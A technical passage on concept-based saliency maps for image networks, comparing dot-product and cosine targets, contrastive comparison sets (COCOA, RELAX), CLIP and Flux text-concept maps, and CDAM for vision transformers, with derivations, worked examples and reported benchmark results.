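In the face experiment, the map for eyeglasses highlighted the right region of the face but not the glasses themselves. The map for "wearing hat" also highlighted bright objects, including teeth and parts of a racket. Either the concept score did not register dark objects such as the glasses, or the gradient calculation lost them.

Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into photographs in one test and black squares in another. For each colour, they computed the concept scores of 20,000 images, half of them with a square. The scores were clearly higher when a square was present, for both colours. In the map for the blue square, the square stood out and the face in the photograph almost vanished. The face also almost vanished in the map for the black square, but only parts of the square's edges lit up, so the map failed to highlight most of a feature that raised the score.

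Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the failure to the last step of Rectified Gradient, which multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. As with input × gradient, a black pixel therefore always scores zero. They put black boxes on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a small classifier to tell which images had a box, with 99.8% accuracy. Only the box was relevant to this task, yet Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside it a score of zero. Without the multiplication, the saliency map highlighted the box. The same change made dark sunglasses visible in the maps for "eyeglasses".

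Rescaling the pixels does not help. Many ImageNet classifiers take pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, where zero is a medium grey, and on this scale the method suppressed the plumage of great grey owls instead.

A concept saliency map can therefore be wrong either because the score doesn't capture the concept or because the saliency method doesn't find the pixels that determine the score. The eyeglasses and the black square were errors of the second kind, and inspecting the concept vector would not have revealed them. An example set full of grass causes an error of the first kind. Even if the gradient is computed correctly, the map will only show that the score depends on grass. Planting an object, as Brocki and Chung did, lets experimenters check the score and the map separately, because they know which images contain the object and where it is.

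### The gradients of a dot product and a cosine

Brocki and Chung mention cosine similarity as an alternative to the dot product, and some later software uses it. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The length of the photograph's representation depends on the pixels, so dividing by it adds a term to the gradient.

Write $h$ for $h(x)$. The dot product has the gradient

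$$\frac{\partial (v\cdot h)}{\partial h} = v,$$

which is the same for every photograph. For the cosine, let $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$ and $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$ be the two vectors scaled to length one, so that $\cos = \hat v\cdot h/\lVert h\rVert$. The derivative of $\lVert h\rVert$ with respect to $h$ is $\hat h$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \cos}{\partial h} = \frac{\hat v}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{(\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert^2} = \frac{\hat v - \cos\cdot\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

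The formula is well known from work on training networks. *Right Makes Might* (2026), for example, derives it for the hidden states of reasoning models. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, explain that the gradient has length $\sin\varphi/\lVert h\rVert$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$, and is perpendicular to $h$. It is perpendicular because lengthening $h$ without turning it leaves the cosine unchanged. A dot-product gradient, by contrast, can change both the length and the direction of a representation, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out for search systems.

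Because of the factor $\sin\varphi$, the gradient is zero when a photograph's representation points exactly along the concept vector. The map is then blank, even though the cosine is at its maximum of 1. Integrated Gradients was designed to address this flat-target problem.

The subtracted term can also be useful when the concept vector is a plain mean without a comparison set. In the earlier example, striped images had the mean (12, 10, 10), the average photograph was (10, 10, 10), and the effect of stripes was (2, 0, 0). For the average photograph, the dot product's gradient is the full concept vector, (12, 10, 10), whose cosine with the stripes direction is 0.65. The cosine's gradient removes the part of the concept vector that lies along (10, 10, 10), leaving a multiple of (1.3, −0.7, −0.7), whose cosine with the stripes direction is 0.82. Cosine maps may therefore look selective even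 without subtracting a comparison mean.

### What the contributions add up to

The subtracted term changes what a heatmap at the last convolutional layer means. If the network ends in global average pooling, $h$ is the mean of $a_{ij}$ over the $Z$ cells of the feature maps, where $a_{ij}$ is the list of activations at cell $(i,j)$.

If the target has gradient $g$ with respect to $h$, pooling passes $g/Z$ back to every cell. Multiplying the activations by this gradient gives each cell's contribution, and the contributions have a simple sum:

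$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,g\cdot a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} m_{ij} = g\cdot h.$$

Draelos and Carin (2020) call this product of activation and gradient HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They prove that in networks with average pooling and one final linear layer, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM and the heatmap of Zhou and colleagues, apart from a constant factor. The same pooling argument applies to a similarity target, so what follows also holds for Grad-CAM before it sets negative values to zero.

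For the dot product, $g = v$ and the contributions add up to $v\cdot h$, the concept score. Each cell's value is its share of the score. For the cosine, they add up to

$$\frac{\hat v\cdot h - \cos\cdot\,\hat h\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \cos - \cos = 0.$$

Unless a cosine map is zero everywhere, it must therefore have both positive and negative cells, whether or not the concept is in the photograph.

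A cell is positive when it contains more of the concept, relative to its overall activity, than the image as a whole does. More exactly, if activations are never negative, the condition is

$$\frac{\hat v\cdot a_{ij}}{\hat h\cdot a_{ij}} > \cos,$$

and $\cos$ is the same ratio for the whole image. A cosine map thus compares regions of one photograph with one another. It cannot show that the concept is missing altogether, or that it is everywhere.

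These sums are exact only if pooling is the only step between the feature maps and the representation. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) shows that a further layer with constant terms leaves a remainder, part of which cannot be assigned to any location. In networks that flatten the feature maps instead of pooling them, the weights can differ from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages the weights across cells, so its contributions may not add up to the score, even when the score is a dot product. Draelos and Carin demonstrate this for class scores.

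### An example with two patches

A tiny image shows the difference. Its feature maps have two cells, or patches, and three features, of which the third responds to stripes:

$$a_1 = (3, 0, 1), \qquad a_2 = (0, 1, 1), \qquad v = (0, 0, 1).$$

Both patches are equally striped. The first also has a lot of something else, say fur.

The mean of the patches is $h = (1.5, 0.5, 1)$, with a length of about 1.87. The dot product with $v$ is 1 and the cosine is about 0.53. For the dot product, each patch contributes $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$. For the cosine, the gradient works out at about $(-0.23, -0.08, 0.38)$, so the first patch contributes

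$$\tfrac12\,(3\times(-0.23) + 1\times 0.38) \approx -0.15$$

and the second contributes $\tfrac12\,(-0.08 + 0.38) \approx +0.15$.

| Map | Furry striped patch | Other striped patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Cosine, lengths held fixed | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The cosine map correctly shows how each patch affects the cosine. Setting the furry patch to zero raises the cosine from 0.53 to 0.71, because the fur lengthened $h$ without bringing it any closer to the stripes vector. Setting the second patch to zero lowers the cosine to 0.32. But a user looking for the stripes would wrongly conclude from the map that they are only in the second patch.

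The last row of the table keeps the cosine as the score and avoids the problem. Stylianou and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, treat the lengths of the two vectors as constants and divide only the dot product among the cells:

$$m_{ij} = \frac{v\cdot a_{ij}}{Z\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

These contributions add up to the cosine, and the map has the same pattern as the dot-product map. In code, stopping the gradient through $\lVert h\rVert$ is enough.

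*Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use gradients. It weights each feature map by how much that feature adds to the cosine similarity, rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1, and sums the weighted maps. In the example, only the third feature gets any weight, so both patches score 1. However, the rescaling always gives some feature a weight of 1, even when the two images have little in common, so a hot region is again not evidence that they are similar.

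Cosine similarity is still useful for comparing scores between photographs. The dot product grows with the length of $h$, which can depend on things other than the concept. Draganov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with objectives based on the cosine and found much shorter representations for images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset not used in training. A dot product would tend to score these images closer to zero whatever they showed. Within a single photograph, though, the length of $h$ is the same for every cell, so dividing by it does not change which cells stand out. It is therefore reasonable to rank photographs by cosine and draw the maps with the dot product.

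### Subtracting the map of an average image

Dot-product maps can mislead too. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, so if $v$ is the plain mean of the examples' activations, $v\cdot a_{ij}$ is never negative. Almost any photograph then gets a positive map, even if it doesn't contain the concept.

The remedy follows from the form of the map. If $M(v)$ is the map for concept vector $v$, before any clipping or rescaling, then

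$$M(v_1 - v_2) = M(v_1) - M(v_2),$$

because $v$ enters only as a list of weights. A user can compute a control map, with the mean representation of many ordinary photographs as the concept vector, and subtract it from the concept map. The result is exactly the map for the difference of the two means, so it makes no difference whether the user subtracts the vectors or the maps. Seeing the control map separately is useful, because it shows which parts of the picture would light up for almost any concept.

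Suppose striped images have the mean (1, 1, 4) and ordinary photographs have the mean (1, 1, 0). A picture without stripes has the patches (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The dot-product map for the striped mean is (1.5, 0.5), which suggests stripes in both patches. The control map, which uses the ordinary mean, is also (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves zero in both patches, which is correct because the picture has no stripes.

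The same subtraction fails for cosine maps. The cosine map for the striped mean is about (−0.04, +0.04) and the control map is (−0.13, +0.13), so the difference is (+0.09, −0.09), which makes the first patch look striped. Cosine similarity scales each concept vector to length one. This shrinks the striped mean more because it is longer, so the part that the two means share no longer cancels.

The subtraction has to come before clipping negative values, taking absolute values or rescaling a map, because the equation no longer holds after any of these operations. It also doesn't hold for Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient, because which gradients they block inside the network depends on $v$.

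### The car and the cloud

A tutorial for pytorch-grad-cam, an open-source library of saliency methods, demonstrates a cosine target with two concepts, a car and a cloud, each represented by a single image. A ResNet50 without its classification layer turns each concept image into a vector of pooled activations. The explanation target for each concept is the cosine similarity between its vector and the representation of another photograph, which shows both a car and clouds. Grad-CAM then produces one heatmap per concept, highlighting the car in one and the sky in the other.

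ResNet50 ends in average pooling, so the contributions in each heatmap add up to zero before clipping. The car map marks the cells that are more car-like than the photograph as a whole, and the cloud map does the same for clouds. A picture with a car below and clouds above suits this comparison well, because each concept has its own region and the other region provides the contrast. Even a picture of a cat on a sofa would get a car map with a positive region, perhaps on the sofa.

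Rescaling the map for display removes the difference between these cases. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, includes code adapted from the library, and Hugging Face hosts a lightly edited copy of one of the library's files. Both set negative values to zero, then subtract the smallest value and divide by the largest. The highest-valued cell therefore ends up at about 1, whether its contribution was 0.15 or 0.0015. In the two-patch example, the cosine map would show the second patch at about 1 and the first at zero.

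Switching the tutorial's target to a dot product would leave two problems. The equal contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 would turn into a blank heatmap, because subtracting the smallest value removes whatever the patches share. The concept vector would still have the weaknesses of a single reference image. Someone adapting the tutorial should build the vector from several cars, subtract the mean of ordinary photographs, and look at the raw contributions and their sum before the library rescales them. It also helps to run the same code on a few pictures without cars, with the same colour scale for all of them.

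## What does a comparison set add to the target?

### An image's similarity to itself

Some similarity targets need neither a class nor a concept. They measure how much an image's representation changes when parts of the image are changed, which shows which parts matter to the representation. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) describes a use for this in a system that finds similar liver CT scans by comparing their representations. The system has no class scores to explain, but its users still need to know which parts of a scan the search relies on.

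Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, take the dot product between the representations of the original photograph $x$ and an altered version $z$:

$$\gamma(z) = h(x)\cdot h(z) = \sum_k h_k(x)\,h_k(z).$$

The activations for the original photograph act as weights, so inactive neurons don't count and strongly active ones count a lot. If the saliency method satisfies completeness, the pixel scores add up to $\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$ minus a constant that depends on the baseline.

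Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use the cosine instead and compute the map by hiding parts of the photograph, as RISE does. They multiply the photograph by a random mask $M_n$ with values between 0 and 1, compare the result with the original, and repeat this for $N$ masks:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x\odot M_n)\big)\,M_{n,ij}.$$

A pixel scores high if the representation tends to stay close to the original when the pixel is visible. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks and claim an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. However, their own formula, $N \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ for an error of $t$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual errors are probably smaller.

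Hiding pixels also avoids the flat-target problem of the cosine, whose gradient is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A photograph's representation points the same way as itself, so plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps of self-similarity are blank for every photograph. Integrated Gradients still works because it starts from a different image, such as a blurred copy, and its scores add up to 1 minus the cosine between the copy and the original. The dot product has a non-zero gradient at the original photograph, but this is the gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$. It shows which pixels would change the representation's length, and a pixel can do that without affecting the direction.

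Wickstrøm and colleagues tested their RELAX maps on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with annotated objects. For a ResNet50 trained with labels, the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object in 72.6% of cases, compared with 67.1% for a gradient method. Thirteen people each chose the best map for ten images, and RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes. But the gradient method was a weak competitor because it averaged the gradients of all the components, which is the same as a dot product with equal weights for every component, active or not. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of hiding pixels from the benefit of a better target.

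A self-similarity map also does not show how the network represents the important parts. Lin and colleagues computed one for a photograph of a mountain and clouds, and the highest and lowest scores were both scattered across the mountain and the clouds.

### Contrastive corpus similarity

Lin and colleagues therefore compare the photograph with an example set and subtract its similarity to a comparison set. They call this target contrastive corpus similarity, and the resulting maps COCOA (contrastive corpus attributions). With $n_+$ examples $x_i$ and $n_-$ comparison images $x'_j$, it is

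$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i}\cos\big(h(x),h(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j}\cos\big(h(x),h(x'_j)\big).$$

A COCOA map shows which pixels make a photograph's representation similar to those of the examples but dissimilar to those of the comparison images. The photograph need not belong to the examples' class, so a user can ask what in a picture of a dog makes it similar to pictures of cats.

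This target is another dot product with a difference of means. As before, $\hat h(x)$ is the representation scaled to length one. A cosine is the dot product of two such vectors, and every term in both sums contains the factor $\hat h(x)$. Taking it out gives

$$\gamma(x) = \hat h(x)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i \hat h(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j \hat h(x'_j)\right).$$

Lin and colleagues call the vector in brackets the contrastive direction. It is the same as the earlier difference of means, except that each representation is scaled to length one before averaging, so a long representation can't dominate the average. Groups of examples count in proportion to their size. If 80 of 100 examples of stripes are tigers and 20 are fish, the average similarity to tigers gets 80% of the weight in the first term.

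As in cosine maps, scaling has the side effect that features shared by both sets no longer cancel. In the earlier example, with (1, 1, 4) for striped images and (1, 1, 0) for ordinary photographs, the contrastive direction is about (−0.47, −0.47, 0.94), which gives negative weights to the two shared features. Using dot products instead of cosines in the target avoids this and gives exactly Brocki and Chung's concept score.

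Subtraction also makes a high score ambiguous. Suppose one region of a photograph raises the average similarity to the examples by 0.10 and leaves the similarity to the comparison images unchanged. Another region raises the similarity to the examples by only 0.01 but lowers the similarity to the comparison images by 0.09. Both regions score 0.10. Equal scores are right if the user wants to know why the photograph looks more like a cat than a dog, but misleading if the user wants to find cat-like features. Computing a separate map for each similarity resolves the ambiguity.

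### Does the comparison set improve the maps?

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three networks:

- a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, which uses no labels and makes the representations of two altered versions of a photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar;
- a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, which also learns from altered versions but doesn't push different photographs apart;
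- a ResNet18 trained with labels on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, to tell normal from abnormal.

They used 100 examples per class and 1,500 random comparison images from the same dataset. For ImageNet, they drew the examples from ten easily recognised classes, such as parachutes and chainsaws. They then explained 250 new images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 50 from MURA.

To score a map, they blurred the image and then restored its pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring. At each stage, a classifier that takes the representation as input computed the probability of the examples' class. The insertion score is the area under this probability curve, so it is high if the map ranks the important pixels first. The deletion score comes from blurring the highest-scoring pixels first, and lower is better. The table gives results with RISE as the saliency method, for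 images from the same class as the examples. Each cell shows insertion, then deletion.

| Target | ImageNet, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | MURA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself (RELAX) | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.704 / 0.600 |
| The same, minus comparison set | 0.424 / 0.141 | 0.632 / 0.279 | 0.730 / 0.534 |
| Similarity to examples only | 0.394 / 0.166 | 0.588 / 0.314 | 0.701 / 0.617 |
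| Examples minus comparison set (COCOA) | 0.456 / 0.126 | 0.663 / 0.256 | 0.840 / 0.415 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

Without a comparison set, using the examples as the target worked no better than using the image itself. On ImageNet, insertion was 0.394 with the examples alone and 0.396 with self-similarity. Adding the comparison set to the examples raised insertion to 0.456. The comparison set helped most on the X-rays, where deletion with the examples alone was barely better than with a random order. Normal and abnormal X-rays look much alike, so the mean of the abnormal ones probably represents mainly what all X-rays share, which the comparison set removes.

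Lin and colleagues repeated the tests with Integrated Gradients and with GradientSHAP, which also averages over noisy copies of the image. Including the results for images from other classes, COCOA had the best average in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was insertion on CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients, where COCOA scored 0.386 and self-similarity scored 0.403. On that dataset, the choice of saliency method mattered more than the choice of target. COCOA's insertion score was 0.508 with GradientSHAP and 0.663 with RISE.

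Using dot products instead of cosines made little difference to COCOA. With RISE, the insertion score on ImageNet was 0.465 with dot products and 0.456 with cosines, and on MURA it was 0.844 and 0.840. These results also support the concept score from the previous section. They give little reason to worry about the side effect of scaling, at least for whole object classes.

When the image belonged to a different class from the examples, self-similarity did worse than a random order. On CIFAR-10 with RISE, its insertion score was 0.039, against 0.070 for the random order and 0.107 for COCOA. This makes sense, because if the image is a dog and the examples are cats, restoring the pixels that make the dog look like itself makes it look less like a cat. On the X-rays, COCOA scored 0.590 and the random order 0.406. On ImageNet, COCOA roughly doubled the random score, but only from 0.0005 to 0.001,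 so the classifier still barely detected the other class.

The method could give good results with a single example, and its scores were similar for all set sizes from 20 to 200 examples. Varying the comparison set between 100 and 5,000 images seemed to have no effect. The single-example result is compatible with the earlier estimate that a vector from one example has a cosine of only about 0.45 with the true direction, because insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, which can be roughly right even if the vector isn't. The ImageNet classes were also easy, and a texture such as stripes might need more examples.

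In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used one original photograph as the whole example set and explained altered versions of it. For a photograph of an English springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face in every version that the classifier got right. After a 90-degree rotation, which SimCLR's training hadn't included, the classifier labelled the dog a llama and the map highlighted its body. This suggests that the face carries the class information in this photograph, but Lin and colleagues judged the maps by eye on only a handful of images.

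### Testing a map with its own target

Lin and colleagues also computed insertion and deletion with contrastive corpus similarity in place of the class probability. COCOA again did best, with an insertion score of 0.195 on ImageNet with RISE, against 0.173 without the comparison set. This test is circular because RISE searches for pixels that raise the similarity when visible, and the test then measures how much revealing those pixels raises it. Lin and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check and call the result unsurprising.

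Such a test can expose a saliency method that overlooks relevant pixels, as Rectified Gradient did with the black square, but not a bad concept vector. If the vector encodes grass as well as stripes, restoring the grass will raise the similarity, and a map that highlights grass will get a good score.

The classifier in the main experiments partly avoids this problem because it was trained on class labels for the whole dataset, not on similarity to 100 examples. Pixels that raise the similarity for the wrong reason therefore don't necessarily raise the class probability. But the classifier isn't independent of the concept score, because both use the same representation, and for the X-rays the classifier is the last layer of the network under study. The examples also came from the classifier's training images, so if a class usually appears on grass, grass may raise the class probability as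 well as the similarity. The test also needs a labelled class, and datasets with labels for parachutes rarely have labels for stripes. To test a map for stripes, someone could train a small classifier on new striped and plain images with varied backgrounds and use its output as the measure.

### Concepts given in words

With some models, a sentence can replace the example images. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it is trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption have representations with a high cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues used the caption "This is a photo of a P" as the example set, where P is the concept. The comparison set was either a caption naming one other concept, Q, or a set of captions naming the CIFAR-100 classes. The proof above still holds, so the target is a dot product with the difference between caption representations.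 Because all the captions begin with the same words, the subtraction should remove most of what those words contribute.

For a photograph of an astronaut, a caption about a woman highlighted her face and a caption about a rocket highlighted the rocket behind her. For a photograph of zebras, both "zebra" and "stripes" highlighted the animals. This shows that a user can ask about stripes without collecting pictures. It doesn't show that CLIP distinguishes stripes from zebras, because the two are in the same place on a zebra. A zebra beside a slatted fence would be a better test. The mountain photograph, whose self-similarity map was hard to read, gave clear results for "mountain" against "clouds" and for "clouds" against "mountain". Lin and colleagues chose these photographs and captions by hand and did not measure how often the maps were right.

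In *Concept Visualization*, Giulivi and Boracchi (2024) use a much larger comparison set of about 7,000 physical objects, each represented by its dictionary definition in WordNet, a database of English words. They cut the image into overlapping squares and use CLIP to compare each square with every definition. A square's score for "sky" is the share of the other concepts whose definitions are less similar to the square than the definition of "sky" is. They prefer this rank to the cosine similarity because a plain blue square contains so little detail that its similarity to every definition, even that of "sky", may be low. A general concept such as "fruit" gets the highest score among its kinds, such as "banana".

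They tested the maps on photographs of birds by drawing a box around the highlighted region. The box matched the true one in 76.2% of the photographs, where a match means that the overlap was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Zhou and colleagues' method, which used a classifier trained on bird species, reached 73.2%. In a second test, 18 students who saw only the maps picked the image's caption from four options correctly 76.4% of the time. Their method had trouble with small objects and with the middle of large ones, where a square may show only the white side of an aeroplane. Because CLIP processes each square separately, the maps describe how it represents the squares, which may differ from how it represents the whole photograph.

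*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) makes maps with Flux, a transformer that generates images from text, instead of CLIP. It feeds concept words and an image through Flux's layers together, letting information flow from the image to the words but not back. A word's score at a patch is the dot product of the word's and the patch's output vectors. A softmax over the words then turns the scores at each patch into shares, so words such as "grass" and "sky" act as a comparison set for "dog".

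Helbling and colleagues tested this comparison on 4,276 images with outlined objects. They divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. This score averaged 65.0% without the softmax and 71.0% with it, while the best CLIP-based method they tried reached 62.0%. However, the softmax makes the shares at every patch add up to one, so some word must get a high share even if none of them fits.

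One useful check is to test a concept that is absent from the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) does this with a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird. The map for "a blue-gray body" highlights the bird, while the map for "a red face" stays close to zero.

Not all recent work uses a comparison set. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) shows plain gradient maps of the cosine between an image and a long description of it. Unlike the gradient of self-similarity, this gradient doesn't vanish, because the image and text representations don't point in exactly the same direction. But the maps show absolute values, so a pixel that lowers the similarity looks the same as one that raises it. The paper presents the maps only as illustrations, for four images.

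### Which model does the map explain?

A map made with CLIP or Flux explains only the model that was used to make it. For example, a CLIP map for "stripes" contains no information about a ResNet50 that classifies zebras, because the map would look the same even if the ResNet50 did not represent stripes at all.

An explanation of CLIP is easy to mistake for an explanation of a classifier built on it. Giulivi and Boracchi imagine a classifier for cats and dogs that uses CLIP's image representations and labels a tiger as a cat. They argue that a map for "feline" could explain the mistake, because it highlights both cats and tigers. The map does show that CLIP represents the two animals as related, but not that the classifier relied on this, because the map is calculated without the classifier.

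Some methods use CLIP to study another network. *TextCAM* (2025) computes heatmaps from the activations of ordinary classifiers such as a ResNet-50 and uses CLIP to describe them in words. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) instead uses CLIP to locate 25 concepts per class in the image, as a step towards explaining a separate classifier. Those concept maps measure similarity in CLIP's latent space, so any link to the classifier has to come from the later steps.

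Another option is to move the concept vector into the classifier's latent space. *TextCAVs* (2024) trains a linear layer to translate between CLIP's representations and those of the network under study, which turns a phrase into a concept vector for that network without example images. *LG-CAV* (2024) trains concept vectors for a classifier with guidance from an image-text model. A saliency map can then use such a vector in the classifier's latent space, so the concept score depends on what the classifier computes.

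However, the translation can go wrong. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) starts from concept vectors for known classes and uses CLIP to find matching words among 20,000 candidates. The words fitted nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but not "frog", and for the handwritten digit 1, the method chose "makefile". According to the paper, the method works badly wherever CLIP classifies badly. A vector that comes from text therefore needs testing on new images in the latent space of the classifier under study, like any other vector.

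## How are concept targets used in vision transformers?

For a vision transformer, the user creates the concept vector by averaging the final output of the [CLS] token over the example images, then compares the output for a new photograph with this average. With average pooling, every cell has a definite share of the score. The [CLS] comparison is harder to turn into a map because the token's output collects information from the patches over many layers, in proportions that depend on attention.

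### An attention map has no target

Attention weights seem a natural choice for a heatmap, since they measure how much the [CLS] token draws from each patch. Maps of the last layer's weights outline the main object especially well in networks trained with DINO. DINO needs no labels because it trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on altered versions of the same image.

The attention map is the same for every class and concept because the network computes the attention weights before the [CLS] output reaches a classifier or a concept vector.

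The weights also leave out what information [CLS] takes from a patch. Each token has a value vector $V_i$ as well as a query and key, and the attention output is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. A patch with a large weight can have a value vector that lowers the stripes score. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, 2025) cites a similar objection by Chefer and colleagues, who argue that attention scores come only from queries and keys and leave out the network's other components. In the image generator Flux, Helbling and colleagues got better maps from the output vectors of attention than from the attention weights between words and patches.

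### Token × gradient in the last layer

Brocki and colleagues designed class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) to add a target to the attention map. For a concept, the target is the concept score from 2019 without a comparison set, $\gamma(x) = \bar h_+\cdot h(x)$, where $h$ is now the [CLS] output. The score of patch $i$ is then

$$S_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial T_{ij}},$$

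where $T_{ij}$ is component $j$ of the patch's token as it enters the last attention layer. For a class map, the class score takes the place of $\gamma$. Positive patches raise the score and negative ones lower it, to a first approximation.

The formula is input × gradient, except that the gradient stops at the last attention layer rather than continuing to the pixels. It is also the product of activation and gradient that Draelos and Carin call HiResCAM, with tokens instead of feature-map cells.

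Before attention, the network applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the components of each token to a standard mean and spread. Brocki and colleagues use the tokens after this step and report that the tokens before it gave far worse results. They don't explain the difference, but it follows from the formula. Token × gradient measures how the score responds when a token becomes slightly longer. Layer normalisation undoes any change of length, and in the last layer a patch can affect [CLS] only through its normalised token. With unnormalised tokens, token × gradient is therefore zero for every patch, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

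Two variants of CDAM average many maps. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the tokens, as SmoothGrad does to pixels, and Integrated CDAM adapts Integrated Gradients to the tokens. Both need about one gradient computation per map, for example 50 for 50 maps, but the earlier layers run only once. Brocki and colleagues recommend trying plain CDAM first and using Smooth CDAM if only fidelity matters.

### Why unattended patches score zero

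In all their experiments, Brocki and colleagues observed that patches with zero attention also had a CDAM score of zero. The formula for $S_i$ expands into one term proportional to the attention weight and another containing the derivative of the attention weights. They concluded that the second term must vanish, but had no theoretical argument for this and would have expected the derivative to be non-zero.

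The derivative of the softmax supplies an argument, although their paper does not include it. Take a single attention head without bias terms. The attention output for [CLS] is

$$\bar z = \sum_m A_m V_m,$$

where the sum runs over all tokens. Let $u$ be the gradient of the concept score with respect to $\bar z$, and let $s_i$ be the attention logit of patch $i$, the match between the [CLS] query and the patch's key before the softmax. Now lengthen token $i$ by a small fraction $t$. This changes $\bar z$ in two ways:

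1. The value vector grows by $tV_i$, which adds $tA_iV_i$ to $\bar z$.
2. The key grows by the same fraction, so the logit rises by $ts_i$. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial A_m/\partial s_i = A_m(\delta_{mi}-A_i)$, where $\delta_{mi}$ is 1 if $m=i$ and 0 otherwise. Summing over all tokens, the change in the weights adds $ts_iA_i(V_i-\bar z)$.

Dividing by $t$ and taking the dot product with $u$ gives

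$$S_i = A_i\big[V_i\cdot u + s_i\,(V_i-\bar z)\cdot u\big].$$

The second term is also proportional to $A_i$, so it doesn't have to vanish. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, but as $s_i$ falls, $A_i$ shrinks exponentially, so $A_is_i$ also goes to zero. With several heads, $S_i$ is a sum of such expressions, one per head. Bias terms change the brackets but not the factor $A_i$.

Brocki and colleagues kept only the first term and interpreted CDAM as attention multiplied by the rate at which the concept score changes in the direction of the patch's value vector. The second term can be larger. Suppose [CLS] attends to three patches of the zebra photograph: the striped flank, some grass and a slat of the fence. Their logits are 4.09, 3.66 and 0, which gives attention weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The last column assumes that the concept score is linear in $\bar z$.

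| Patch | Attention | Evidence for stripes, $V_i\cdot u$ | CDAM score | Fall in concept score if the last layer cannot attend to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.99 | 0.85 |
| Grass | 0.39 | −0.5 | −1.53 | −0.60 |
| Fence | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fence has the strongest evidence for stripes but is almost blank in the map. The map is correct for the last layer, where hiding the fence would hardly change the score, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the blank area has no stripes.

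A patch with a negative CDAM score may still contain some of the concept, just less than the attended patches do on average. For example, if the evidence in the grass were +0.2 instead of −0.5, its score would still be about −0.65, because attention to the grass reduces attention to patches with more evidence.

The [CLS] token itself creates a further gap. It carries information from earlier layers into the last one, where a residual connection adds that information directly to the attention output. If [CLS] picked up the fence's stripes in the eighth layer, they can raise the concept score without appearing in the saliency map at the fence or any other patch.

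Removing a patch before the first layer captures these earlier routes. In an earlier version of their paper, Brocki and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and recorded the change in a class score. These changes correlated at 0.44 with CDAM, 0.34 with relevance propagation and 0.10 with the attention map. Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation multiplies attention weights by their gradients in each layer and accumulates the results. A correlation of 0.44 leaves much of the variation unexplained, but the removal scores are also imperfect, since removing one patch of a striped flank may change little if its neighbours contain the same stripes.

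### Hammers, trunks and stripes

Brocki and colleagues made their concept maps with a small DINO-trained transformer that uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels. They built each concept vector from 30 images of one ImageNet class, without training a classifier.

When given the hammer vector and a photograph of several tools, CDAM mainly highlighted the hammer. It also gave positive scores to the wooden handles of screwdrivers and to a ratchet's socket, which looks somewhat like a hammer's metal head. Most of the other tools received negative scores. The 30 example hammers probably have wooden handles in common, so the vector represents those handles too, as it would any feature the examples share. Brocki and colleagues therefore distinguish the concept in the selected images from the class name used to select them.

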